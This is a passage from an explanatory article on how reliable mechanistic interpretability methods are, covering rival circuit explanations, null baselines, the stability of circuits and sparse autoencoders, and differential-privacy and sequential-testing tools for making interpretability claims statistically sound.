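They then repeated the search on networks of different sizes, trained on various logic gates. Among networks where the search found at least one explanation, the median number rose as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped the densest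 circuits.

However, the totals make the disagreement look larger than it is. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and the first two differ only in what the output neuron would do if two earlier signals were both 0, a combination that no input produces. Other pairs differ more seriously, such as the two interpretations that swap NAND and NOR.

It is also unclear how far the result carries over to large models. A network that learns only XOR has plenty of spare capacity, and the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several gates at once, up to about four. A language model has to do much more with its neurons, which might leave less room for rival explanations, but it also has many more neurons to combine. The team also searched the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found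 3,209 valid circuits. But those layers had only three neurons each, so this search also covered very few neurons.

Preferring the simplest explanation rules out some rivals, but it doesn't distinguish between the NAND and NOR readings, which use the same neurons and the same number of gates. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject an entirely different account of how the network works.

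### Matching any algorithm to any network

An interchange test needs a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, and researchers often train a map to make the two agree. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what such agreement means if the map can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that a perfect map then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network, provided that:

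1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some setting of the layer's activations produces that output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof uses the map as a lookup table. The second condition guarantees that the activations identify the network's input, so the map can assign the algorithm's variables the values they should have on that input. When a researcher swaps one of these values, the algorithm implies a certain output. The third condition guarantees that some activations make the network produce that output, and the map can translate the swapped values into those activations. The network then passes every interchange test, but the map performs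 the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

The theorem's premises are hard to reject. Sutter and colleagues show that the second premise almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice. A stronger objection is that the theorem proves only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited amount of data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

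Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity on the indirect-object task, using Pythia, a family of open language models. Their algorithm's single variable recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a complex non-linear map, the algorithm reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the experiment succeeded even without the fifth condition. On a simpler yes-or-no task, which asks whether two pairs of vectors are either both equal or both unequal, a complex map scored over 80% on an untrained network.

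The map for the indirect-object task failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, so testing on new names would have exposed the problem. One of the algorithms for the vector task, which begins by copying the first vector, never scored much above 50% with any map. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for this algorithm too, but Sutter and colleagues think the networks they used as maps were too small to learn it.

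Researchers usually respond by restricting the map, most often to linear functions. The theorem then no longer applies, and the results look more sensible. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear map came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and its accuracy rose roughly as the model's did. They recommend the restriction when researchers have reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant features linearly.

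But restricting the map to linear functions assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and a test that relies on this assumption can't also confirm it. A linear map may miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear form, but a non-linear map may seem to find a variable that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves. A researcher who reports a high score should at least say what kind of map she used, how it scored on new kinds of input, and how the same procedure scored on an untrained network.

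### Null baselines

The score on an untrained network is a null baseline, the score a tool gets when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that shares several authors with the exhaustive search, takes its title from a well-known 2009 demonstration in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found regions of the brain that predicted the emotional content, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

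The position paper reproduces the effect in BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could predict this with some success. A statistical correction should remove the correlations. The probe is harder to handle because its accuracy may be well above chance and still no better than that of the same kind of probe on other random networks, so it should be compared with those probes rather than with chance.

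A better one is to run the same tool on the trained network and on $B$ randomised copies. If the trained network scores $s$ and the copies score $s_1,\dots,s_B$, a standard test calculates

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of copies with } s_b\ge s}{B+1}.$$

If a trained network beats all 20 randomised copies, $p=1/21$, or just under 0.05. Null baselines can therefore take little compute, and several need no more than one extra run of the model. Researchers can also randomise only one block of the network, rotate the activations at one layer, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained copy. Randomising one block gives more information about that block than randomising the whole network, which tests whether training made a difference.

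Some published findings survive such comparisons better than others:

| Finding | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read a property from the activations | Random weights | Some findings disappear and the remaining effects shrink considerably |
| The features of a sparse autoencoder look interpretable | Random weights | Such features appear there too |
| A non-linear map matches the indirect-object algorithm | Random weights | The untrained model also scores 100% |
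| A linear map matches the indirect-object algorithm | Earlier stages of training | Only the fully trained model comes close to 100% |
| The indirect-object circuit is faithful | Random circuits in the same model | The circuit does better, even against circuits with 90% of the connections |

Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features even from transformers with random weights. A random network still responds differently to different words, so an autoencoder may recover patterns that were already in the text. Trained models could still have features that they learned and use, but a label that makes sense to a reader is poor evidence that the model learned the feature. Researchers need another measure on which trained networks do better than random ones, such as how much changing the feature affects the model's output.

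*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such artefacts a low bar, and the XOR search shows why. All of the roughly 45,500 explanations described a trained network that did compute XOR. Some of them might well beat a null baseline, but that would not help the researcher choose between them.

### Stating what the evidence leaves open

The position paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation as an estimate, in the statistical sense. An explanation $e$ should answer certain questions about a network $N$, such as "what would the output be if this activation were 0?" Write $q(N)$ for the true answer to a question $q$, $S_e(q)$ for the explanation's answer and $D$ for a measure of the error. If $\mu$ specifies which questions count and how much, the explanation's average error is

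$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(N),\,S_e(q)\big)\big].$$

An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest error among those the researcher is willing to consider. Faithfulness and interchange intervention accuracy are both ways of measuring this error, using different sets of questions. Treating them this way makes it easier to see why several explanations pass the same tests and what would reduce their number.

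With probes and sparse autoencoders, the problem is often that many different predictors fit the same data. The position paper calls this underspecification, and the main remedy is to consider a narrower class of explanations, such as only linear probes. With circuits, the problem is often overdetermination, where the network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour. The main remedy there is to ask more questions. In the six-component network from the start of this section, asking what happens when $v_1$ or $v_2$ alone is set to 0 eliminates both rival circuits. If some explanation answers every question correctly, asking fewer questions never helps, because it can only let more explanations pass.

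*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends a similar order of work. The researcher first states the quantity her claim is about, then checks whether her evidence rules out other values of it. Usually several explanations fit the evidence equally well, and she should report the whole set, known as an equivalence class.

The same paper sorts claims by the causal ladder, whose three rungs are observing what goes together, intervening to see what changes, and working out what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Labelling a feature by the inputs that activate it gives first-rung evidence, and ablation gives second-rung evidence. The paper places the claim that a feature corresponds to the concept in its label on the third rung, so neither kind of evidence is enough to establish it.

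This requirement applies even though researchers can rerun a network with any activation changed, because changing an activation doesn't make a message more or less urgent. To test whether $u$ in the mail model means "urgent", a researcher would need to know what $u$ would have been if the same message had been less urgent and otherwise identical. She can approximate this by rewriting messages, though a calmer version will usually also be longer or have fewer exclamation marks.

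A careful claim about the other input, $c$, might read as follows. The quantity is the share of flagged messages in last month's mail that lose their flag when she replaces $c$ with its value on a stranger's message. She allowed only swaps of $u$ or $c$ between messages in that sample. Since nearly all the strangers' messages were newsletters, at least two explanations fit the evidence: "urgent and from a client" and "urgent and not a newsletter". A good next experiment is to give the model an urgent personal letter from a stranger, because only the second explanation predicts that the model will flag it.

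### Auditing a claim

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a neural network learns group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes adding hours on a clock face. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

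Lan and colleagues propose that the field develop shared guidelines for auditing such claims. Several of their examples would help to expose a rival explanation:

- Run the tool on random weights and shuffled labels, and reject an explanation that survives unchanged.
- Test alternative hypotheses as well as the preferred one.
- Ablate several components together, in different combinations, to look for backup pathways.
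- Repeat the analysis with other prompts, data sets and random seeds.
- Check that the tool recovers a known mechanism before applying it to an unknown one.

Their worked example is an imaginary study of a model that reads short descriptions of patients and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. Auditors reproduce the main results with new random seeds and similar prompts, so the study looks sound. Then they notice that it measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they measure the margin between "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several of the supposedly important components have almost no effect or a negative one. Reproducing the study could not have revealed this, because the reproduction used the same measure.

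Lan and colleagues mention a researcher who retested the indirect-object circuit with causal scrubbing. The explanation recovered only fractions of the original logit differences, much less than the published faithfulness score suggests, but the researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers. A checklist can make sure that someone runs a second test, but people still have to decide what to conclude when the two tests disagree. Lan and colleagues warn against treating their guidelines as a definitive test of quality and want the field to try them out before anyone relies on them.

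### When several explanations are harmless

Physicists have long worked with rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different quantities but predict the same result for every experiment, so an engineer can use either one.

The same reasoning applies to neural networks. It is safe to act on any of the surviving explanations if they all make the same predictions about every input and intervention that matters for the decision. Two circuit interpretations that differ only in what they predict for a combination of signals that no input produces are equally good for predicting the network's behaviour, but they might not be equally good for editing it, because an edit could produce that combination. Someone who only wants to know what the six-component network outputs can use either $\{v_1\}$ or $\{v_2,v_4\}$,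 but both circuits would mislead someone who wants to remove a component.

The dispute over patching through dormant pathways can also be understood this way. Méloux and colleagues point out that Wu and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. That is a good defence if the aim is prediction and control, but not if the aim is to learn which pathway the model normally uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that claims of practical usefulness need a null baseline too, since a meaningless explanation might do just as well on the same benchmark.

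Whether two explanations are interchangeable can change even if the model doesn't. As long as the only non-clients who write to the firm are sending newsletters, it doesn't matter whether the mail model detects clients or the absence of a newsletter. If the firm starts to advertise, people who are not yet clients will send it urgent letters, and the two explanations will lead to different predictions about whether anyone reads those letters within the hour.

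## Stability, and what differential privacy adds

The researcher who studied the mail model can cheaply repeat her analysis on another month's mail. If the second analysis finds different inputs to the AND, at least one of the two results is wrong or incomplete. A tool is stable if it returns nearly the same result when the data, the random seed or the settings change slightly. Write $T(D,s,\lambda)$ for the result of tool $T$ on data $D$ with seed $s$ and settings $\lambda$, and add primes for the changed versions. Stability is then the average similarity

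$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{sim}\big(T(D,s,\lambda),\;T(D',s',\lambda')\big)\big].$$

Whether a tool is stable depends on what changed and by how much, so a tool can be stable to new data but unstable to new settings. The usual measure of similarity between circuits is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 connections each that share 12 have an index of $12/28$, or 0.43.

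A stable result can still be false, as with the saliency maps that stay the same when the model's parameters change. Other tools can have a milder form of this fault. If urgent messages usually contain exclamation marks in both January and February, the researcher will label $u$ "urgent" both times, even if it detects only the exclamation marks. Repeating an analysis on new datasets reveals only the errors that vary between them.

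### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when a researcher repeats the search for them. They studied edge attribution patching and its variants, which use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, because patching all 32,491 connections of GPT-2 small on every prompt takes too long. The methods average these estimates over a set of prompts and keep the connections with the highest scores.

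Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and two versions of the newer, larger Llama-3.2-1B, one of them tuned to follow instructions. The tasks were the indirect-object task, completing a range of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. They changed the data in three ways. In the bootstrap, they drew prompts at random from the original set 100 times, with replacement, so that each new set repeated some prompts and left out others. They also generated new prompts of the same kind, and paraphrased the prompts for two of the tasks. The table gives the average overlap between the resulting circuits and, in brackets, the share of inputs on which a circuit's answer differed from the model's.

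| Task and model | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 (11%) | 0.88 (3%) | 0.89 (1%) |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 (66%) | 0.86 (15%) | 0.88 (16%) |
| Indirect object, Llama (instruction-tuned) | 0.34 (69%) | 0.76 (22%) | 0.74 (18%) |
| Later year, Llama | 0.42 (21%) | 0.74 (24%) | 0.64 (22%) |
| Later year, Llama (instruction-tuned) | 0.33 (21%) | 0.51 (18%) | 0.85 (17%) |
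| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 (8%) | 1.00 (6%) | – |
| Verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 (80%) | 0.80 (77%) | – |
| Verb agreement, Llama (instruction-tuned) | 0.69 (75%) | 0.77 (74%) | – |

A method can be stable, finding much the same circuit each time, even when that circuit does not reproduce the model's behaviour. For verb agreement in Llama, the circuits found with new prompts had an average overlap of 0.80 but disagreed with the model on 77% of inputs.

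On the five rows with all three kinds of change, the average overlap was 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. This pattern is strange because statisticians use the bootstrap to approximate the effect of new data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust. Repeated prompts may also distort the method's results, in which case the bootstrap figures exaggerate how much a circuit would change in practice. Either way, reporting only one of the three columns would be misleading.

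Some of the circuits are also so small that one borderline connection changes their measured overlap a lot. Several of the instruction-tuned Llama's circuits for the indirect-object task had fewer than ten connections, and two circuits with seven connections each, six of them shared, have a Jaccard index of only 0.75. The index also counts every connection equally, so replacing a connection at the core of a circuit lowers it as much as replacing a peripheral one.

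Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues patched GPT-2 small's connections exactly, without the gradient estimate, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With the estimate, it often exceeded the mean. More prompts would make the averages steadier, but they can still hide that the model uses a connection on some prompts and not on others.

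Changing the settings could have a larger effect than changing the data. On the year task, two variants of the method found circuits of 28 and 10 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086, yet they failed to match the model on similar shares of inputs, 19% and 20%. The team also varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small. Of the 32,491 possible connections, only 464 appeared in any circuit, and a handful appeared in more than 80% of them. The circuits therefore mostly shared a small core and left out most of the network, but varied widely in which other connections they included.

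Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- report the average overlap and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap samples;
- justify their settings, and say so if a mechanism appears only under some of them;
- vary the strength of the intervention, since the circuits in GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise that the team added to the input.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap is above 0.8. In the bootstrap column, only GPT-2's circuit for verb agreement meets that standard. Llama's circuits for verb agreement show why researchers also need a limit on error.

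Instability doesn't prove that several explanations fit equally well. Some of it may come from small samples and rough estimates, which more data and better methods could fix, whereas non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data. The study also covers only one family of discovery methods, three simple tasks and models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Its authors expect other methods to be similarly unstable, because they too average scores over a finite dataset and apply a cut-off, which can turn small differences in scores into different circuits.

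### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Random seeds matter more for sparse autoencoders, because training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. Both saw the same data in the same order, and only their random initial weights differed.

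An algorithm matched features one to one between the two dictionaries, maximizing the average similarity, once using their encoder directions and once using their decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

By this definition, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Larger autoencoders, with 131,000 features and trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one. With nine seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one autoencoder still appeared in none of the others.

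Many of the unshared features look meaningful. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use this description to predict where it was active. Its closest available match in the other autoencoder responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Shared features had better descriptions on average, though, so a feature's appearance in both autoencoders is some evidence of its quality.

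How many features recur depends on how the autoencoder is designed and trained. Earlier studies found that more than 90% of features were shared between seeds in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and an older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total strength of the active features. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that, even at the same level of sparsity, this type is more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active. They also found less overlap with larger dictionaries and more with longer training. They conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

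Later work suggests that the disagreement may be less serious than it appears from the percentages. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and fall into groups that do recur. Each group may span the same small region of activation space each time it recurs, even though its individual features differ. If so, a claim about the region could be reliable even when a claim about a single feature isn't.

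Ghosh and colleagues also compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction, the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality, was already close to the reference's with 5 million tokens, so it is a poor guide to whether features would reappear.

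They prove that, as the amount of data grows, training on part of it and training on all of it lead to the same features if four conditions hold. Both runs must have the same objective, the average loss on the data must approach the true average, training must find the best solution, and only one set of features may achieve it. More data helps with the second condition but doesn't guarantee the third or fourth. Paulo and Belrose attribute instability to the failure of the third, because the training objective has many local optima and different starting points lead to different ones.

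### Differential privacy as a form of stability

Repeating an analysis shows how much the result changed on the datasets that someone tried. Differential privacy limits how much it can change on any dataset. Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006 to let institutions publish statistics without revealing much about any one person. A randomised analysis $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $A$ of possible outputs,

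$$\Pr[M(D)\in A]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in A]+\delta .$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, nobody can reliably tell from the output whether a particular record was in the data. In interpretability, the records would usually be prompts, and the purpose would be stability rather than privacy.

Suppose the firm wants to publish what share of 1,000 messages its model flagged. Changing one message alters the share by at most 0.001. If the firm adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with an average size of $0.001/\varepsilon$, the published figure satisfies the definition with $\delta=0$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the average size of the noise is one percentage point.

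Two properties make the definition useful for longer analyses. The first, post-processing, is that anything computed from a private output without going back to the data is also private, with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The second, composition, is that $k$ analyses that are each $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private are together at least $(k\varepsilon,k\delta)$-private, even if the analyst chooses each one after seeing the earlier results. For small $\varepsilon$, a more careful calculation shows that the total $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon$ if we allow a slightly larger $\delta$.

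Differential privacy is a form of stability, because changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. Suppose that a private tool with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$ includes a certain component in its circuit on 95% of runs. Replacing one prompt can raise the chance of leaving the component out from 5% to at most $e^{0.1}\times 5\%$, or 5.5%. Replacing ten prompts can raise it to at most $e^{1}\times 5\%$, or 13.6%. These bounds hold for any replacement prompts, including ones an opponent chose to do as much damage as possible.

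Differential privacy constrains only the probabilities of a tool's outputs, so two runs on the same data may still give different circuits. A tool that ignored the data and picked a circuit at random would be perfectly private but would almost never pick the same circuit twice. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent errors that occur on every dataset, such as mistaking exclamation marks for urgency.

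### Choosing a question after seeing the answers

Researchers usually test a hypothesized circuit, revise it after seeing the results, and test it again on the same prompts until the score is good. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, and it can make a false hypothesis look well supported.

Suppose the mail model flags half of a sample of 1,000 messages, and the researcher has 1,000 candidate features that are effectively coin flips, unrelated to the flags. She measures how often each feature agrees with the flags. By chance, some agree slightly more than half the time and others slightly less. She reverses the features that agree less than half the time and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. Her rule will match about 79% of the flags in the sample and 50% on new mail.

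Only the last of her 1,001 questions depended on earlier answers. If she had fixed all of them in advance, a standard bound would have guaranteed, with 95% confidence, that every answer was within about 7 percentage points of the truth. The answer for her final rule was off by 29 points because she built the rule from chance patterns in her sample.

A private analysis can't do this. A rule that fits its sample much better than the population must give the records in the sample better scores than it would have given them if they had been left out. But leaving out one record barely changes the probability that a private analysis chooses any particular rule. Let $q$ be a question that scores each record between 0 and 1, and suppose that a private analysis chooses $q$ after looking at a sample $S$ from a population $P$. On average over samples,

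$$\mathbb{E}[q(S)]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[q(P)]+\delta ,$$

where $q(S)$ and $q(P)$ are the mean scores in the sample and the population. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and a negligible $\delta$, the chosen question can look at most about 5 percentage points better on the sample than it really is, on average.

Dwork and colleagues proved in 2015 that this also holds with high probability, and Bassily and colleagues gave a sharper version in 2016. Their theorem assumes that the sample consists of independent draws from the population and contains at least about $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ records. The sample mean and the population mean of the chosen question then differ by at most a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$, except with a probability of order $\delta/\varepsilon$.

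To use the theorem, the researcher never looks at the data directly. She submits questions to a program that returns each answer with some noise. Because she sees only private answers, post-processing makes her next question private too, no matter how she thinks of it, and composition covers the whole series. For $k$ questions and an error of at most $\alpha$, the required sample sizes are as follows, leaving out constants and (in the last two rows) logarithms:

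| Method | Records needed | With $k=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| All questions fixed in advance | $\ln k/\alpha^2$ | 3,700 |
| Adaptive questions, private answers | $\sqrt{k}/\alpha^2$ | 40,000 |
| Adaptive questions, fresh data for each | $k/\alpha^2$ | 4 million |

The square root comes from composition. If the whole series has a privacy budget of about $\alpha$, each answer gets about $\alpha/\sqrt{k}$. The noise needed for an average over $n$ records is then about $\sqrt{k}/(n\alpha)$, which is at most $\alpha$ once $n$ reaches $\sqrt{k}/\alpha^2$.

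These figures are only orders of magnitude, and for a few dozen questions the constants could cancel the private method's advantage. The method is most useful when records are scarce. A template can produce millions of sentences about Mary and John, so someone studying the indirect-object circuit can generate new ones for every test. The firm, however, would have to pay a person to read and label each additional message.

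### Certifying a circuit against changes in the data

The stability that comes with privacy has reached interpretability through work on image classifiers. An attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering an image slightly. Lécuyer and colleagues showed in 2019 how to rule this out for small alterations by adding random noise inside the classifier, so that its output is differentially private with respect to the image. If the average scores for two labels are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the definition of privacy implies that the first label stays ahead after the alteration whenever

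$$p_1 \;>\; e^{2\varepsilon}p_2+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

Later work found tighter bounds and named the approach randomised smoothing. The method runs a procedure many times on randomly disturbed inputs, takes a vote among the results, and uses the winning margin to calculate how much the input can change without changing the result.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, applied this to the discovery of circuits, with the set of example inputs taking the place of the image. Their method works with any discovery algorithm:

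1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on what remains and record which components it includes.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Certify a component as in the circuit if a statistical test shows that the algorithm would include it in more than a share $\tau$ of such runs, and as out if the same is true of exclusion. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the component out of the final circuit.

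The method then gives a number of edits $r$ that the decision can survive, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

$$r=\left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor .$$

This formula follows from the condition for image classifiers. If someone edits $r$ examples, a run deletes all of them with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, and the edits then make no difference. Random deletion is therefore private for $r$ edits with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. Putting these values into the condition, with $p$ for inclusion and $1-p$ for exclusion, gives $p>1.5-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. For images, Anani and colleagues used $p_{\text{del}}=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, so $r=1$. This makes $\delta$ 0.4, which is too large to protect privacy but small enough to preserve a 95% majority.

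Under the theorem, a certified decision stays the same for every dataset within $r$ edits, but the proof establishes only that the majority stays on the same side. In the image setting, one edit could reduce a component's share of the votes from 95% to 55%. The component would still have a majority, but the method would now abstain and leave it out of the circuit. The method therefore guarantees only that no certified component switches to the opposite verdict, with 99.9% confidence for all components together.

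The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and at least as accurate by the measure Anani and colleagues chose. In the table, size is the share of the network's channels or connections in the circuit at its best accuracy.

| Test | Whole model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Size, ordinary | Size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
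| Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| Harder indirect object, with distracting text | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

Anani and colleagues found a separate circuit for each class of object in photographs and tested it only on images of that class. A crocodile circuit that always output "crocodile" would therefore score 100%. On the difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94% accurate, compared with 7% for the whole model, so they can't be reproducing what the model does with those images. They may have isolated the evidence for a class from whatever misleads the whole model, as Anani and colleagues believe, or they may simply favour that class. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would help distinguish these explanations.

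There is better evidence that abstaining is useful. Circuits selected by a plain majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, without the threshold, were less accurate than the certified circuits on all five image datasets. For a class of digital watches, the certified components responded to watch faces and dials, while many of those on which the method abstained responded to hands and wrists. Repeating the certification with 40 different seeds gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.97. On a vision transformer, however, the best certified and best ordinary circuits differed in accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

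For language tasks, the method certified circuits against many more edits, but the largest numbers are hard to interpret. The circuit for the indirect-object task is certified against nine edits to a set of 100 prompts, based on runs that kept five prompts on average. On the year task with altered test prompts, the certificate covers 59 edits, but the deletion probability is 99%, so a run keeps one prompt on average and about 37% of runs would keep none. Runs that keep no prompts give the same result regardless of the edits, so they could account for much of the certified stability. If the software excludes these runs, the formula for $r$ no longer applies as it stands.

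The extra computation is modest where scores for individual examples can be stored and reused. On one image network, 1,000 runs took 2.4 times as long as a single run. The number of examples is a tighter constraint, because a large $r$ requires deleting most of them. With 50 images per class, accuracy fell noticeably when Anani and colleagues required a guarantee against 11 edits. With 1,000 images per class, they could guarantee against 59 edits and still do better than ordinary circuits.

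### Error bounds that survive repeated checking

Certified Circuits concerns changes in the data, but a researcher can also mislead herself by checking a circuit's score after 100 prompts and adding more until it looks good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at a sample size chosen in advance. If she checks it repeatedly and stops when the result is favourable, it will miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

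Asiaee addresses this problem with a method from sequential statistics that doesn't use differential privacy. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1,C_2,\dots$, one for each sample size, such that

$$\Pr(\theta\in C_n \text{ for every } n)\;\ge\;1-\gamma ,$$

where $\theta$ is the true average score and $\gamma$ is the accepted risk of error. Because all the intervals are correct together with this probability, the researcher can look as often as she likes and stop whenever she wants.

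The simplest way to construct one is to divide the risk $\gamma$ among the sample sizes. If sample size $n$ gets $\gamma_n=6\gamma/(\pi^2n^2)$, the shares sum to $\gamma$, and the interval extends $\sqrt{\ln(2/\gamma_n)/(2n)}$ on either side of the observed average. With $\gamma=0.05$, that is 7 percentage points on either side after 2,000 prompts, which is too wide for many purposes.

A second way to construct the interval uses an imaginary gambler for every possible value $m$ of the true average. Each gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each new score, at odds that would be fair if $m$ were correct. If $m$ is correct, the chance that its gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The researcher therefore rules out every $m$ whose gambler has reached 20 units, and the remaining values form the interval. When the scores vary little, the gamblers for wrong values reach 20 units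 quickly, so the interval shrinks fast.

On the indirect-object circuits, the betting method reduced the margin after 2,000 prompts from 7 percentage points to about half a point. For the circuit of 13 heads, Asiaee could certify a recovery of at least 90% after 102 prompts, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method. The choice of method can also change a conclusion. Two simplified versions of a digit classifier differed by 3.3 percentage points in how often they disagreed with the original. The simpler method's margin of 6.7 points was too wide to show which version was better, but the betting method's margin of 1.6 points was narrow enough to do so.

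The method also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure. She draws some interventions from the original distribution $\Pi$ and the rest from a distribution of her choice, which she may revise as results come in. If $q_t$ is the resulting mixture at step $t$, she multiplies the score for intervention $I_t$ by $\Pi(I_t)/q_t(I_t)$. Interventions she has made more common then count for less, which keeps the average from drifting towards them.

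In Asiaee's experiments, targeted sampling, which used earlier failures to guide later tests, needed more tests than ordinary random sampling. Showing that a poor simplification had a fidelity below 70% took a median of 118 tests with targeted sampling and 88 with random sampling. Showing that a better one had a fidelity of at least 90% took 3,800 with targeted sampling and 1,217 with random sampling. There were only five runs of each kind, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but targeted sampling doesn't seem to reduce the number of tests needed to certify a claim. It may still help researchers collect examples of failure.

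Asiaee also simulated the behaviour the method is meant to protect against, checking the interval after every ten samples and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. Over 500 runs, the 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

The guarantee requires scores between 0 and 1, independent inputs from a stated distribution and a single claim fixed in advance. If the researcher draws repeatedly from the same 500 messages, the bound applies to those messages, not the firm's mail in general. If she compares 20 circuits and reports the best, she must divide the accepted risk by 20. The method lets her use earlier results to choose interventions and decide when to stop, while differentially private answers let her revise the hypothesis itself.

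The mail model gets new messages every day, so she can often avoid the problem. She can develop her explanation on January's mail, write it down, and start a confidence sequence on February's. If the February results lead her to redefine "urgent", she has a new claim and should test it from the start on messages that arrive after the change. She would need differentially private answers only if she wanted to reuse the February mail, for instance because someone had already spent three weeks labelling it.

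## A small known circuit that calls unexplained functions

No matter how often the researcher tests her account of the mail model, it doesn't explain two of the functions, `urgent` and `from_client`. For a large model, a partial explanation like this may be the best anyone can get. With a theory of half-explained models, she would know what she can conclude from the part she understands and what she needs to measure about the rest.

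### The Alignment Project's proposal

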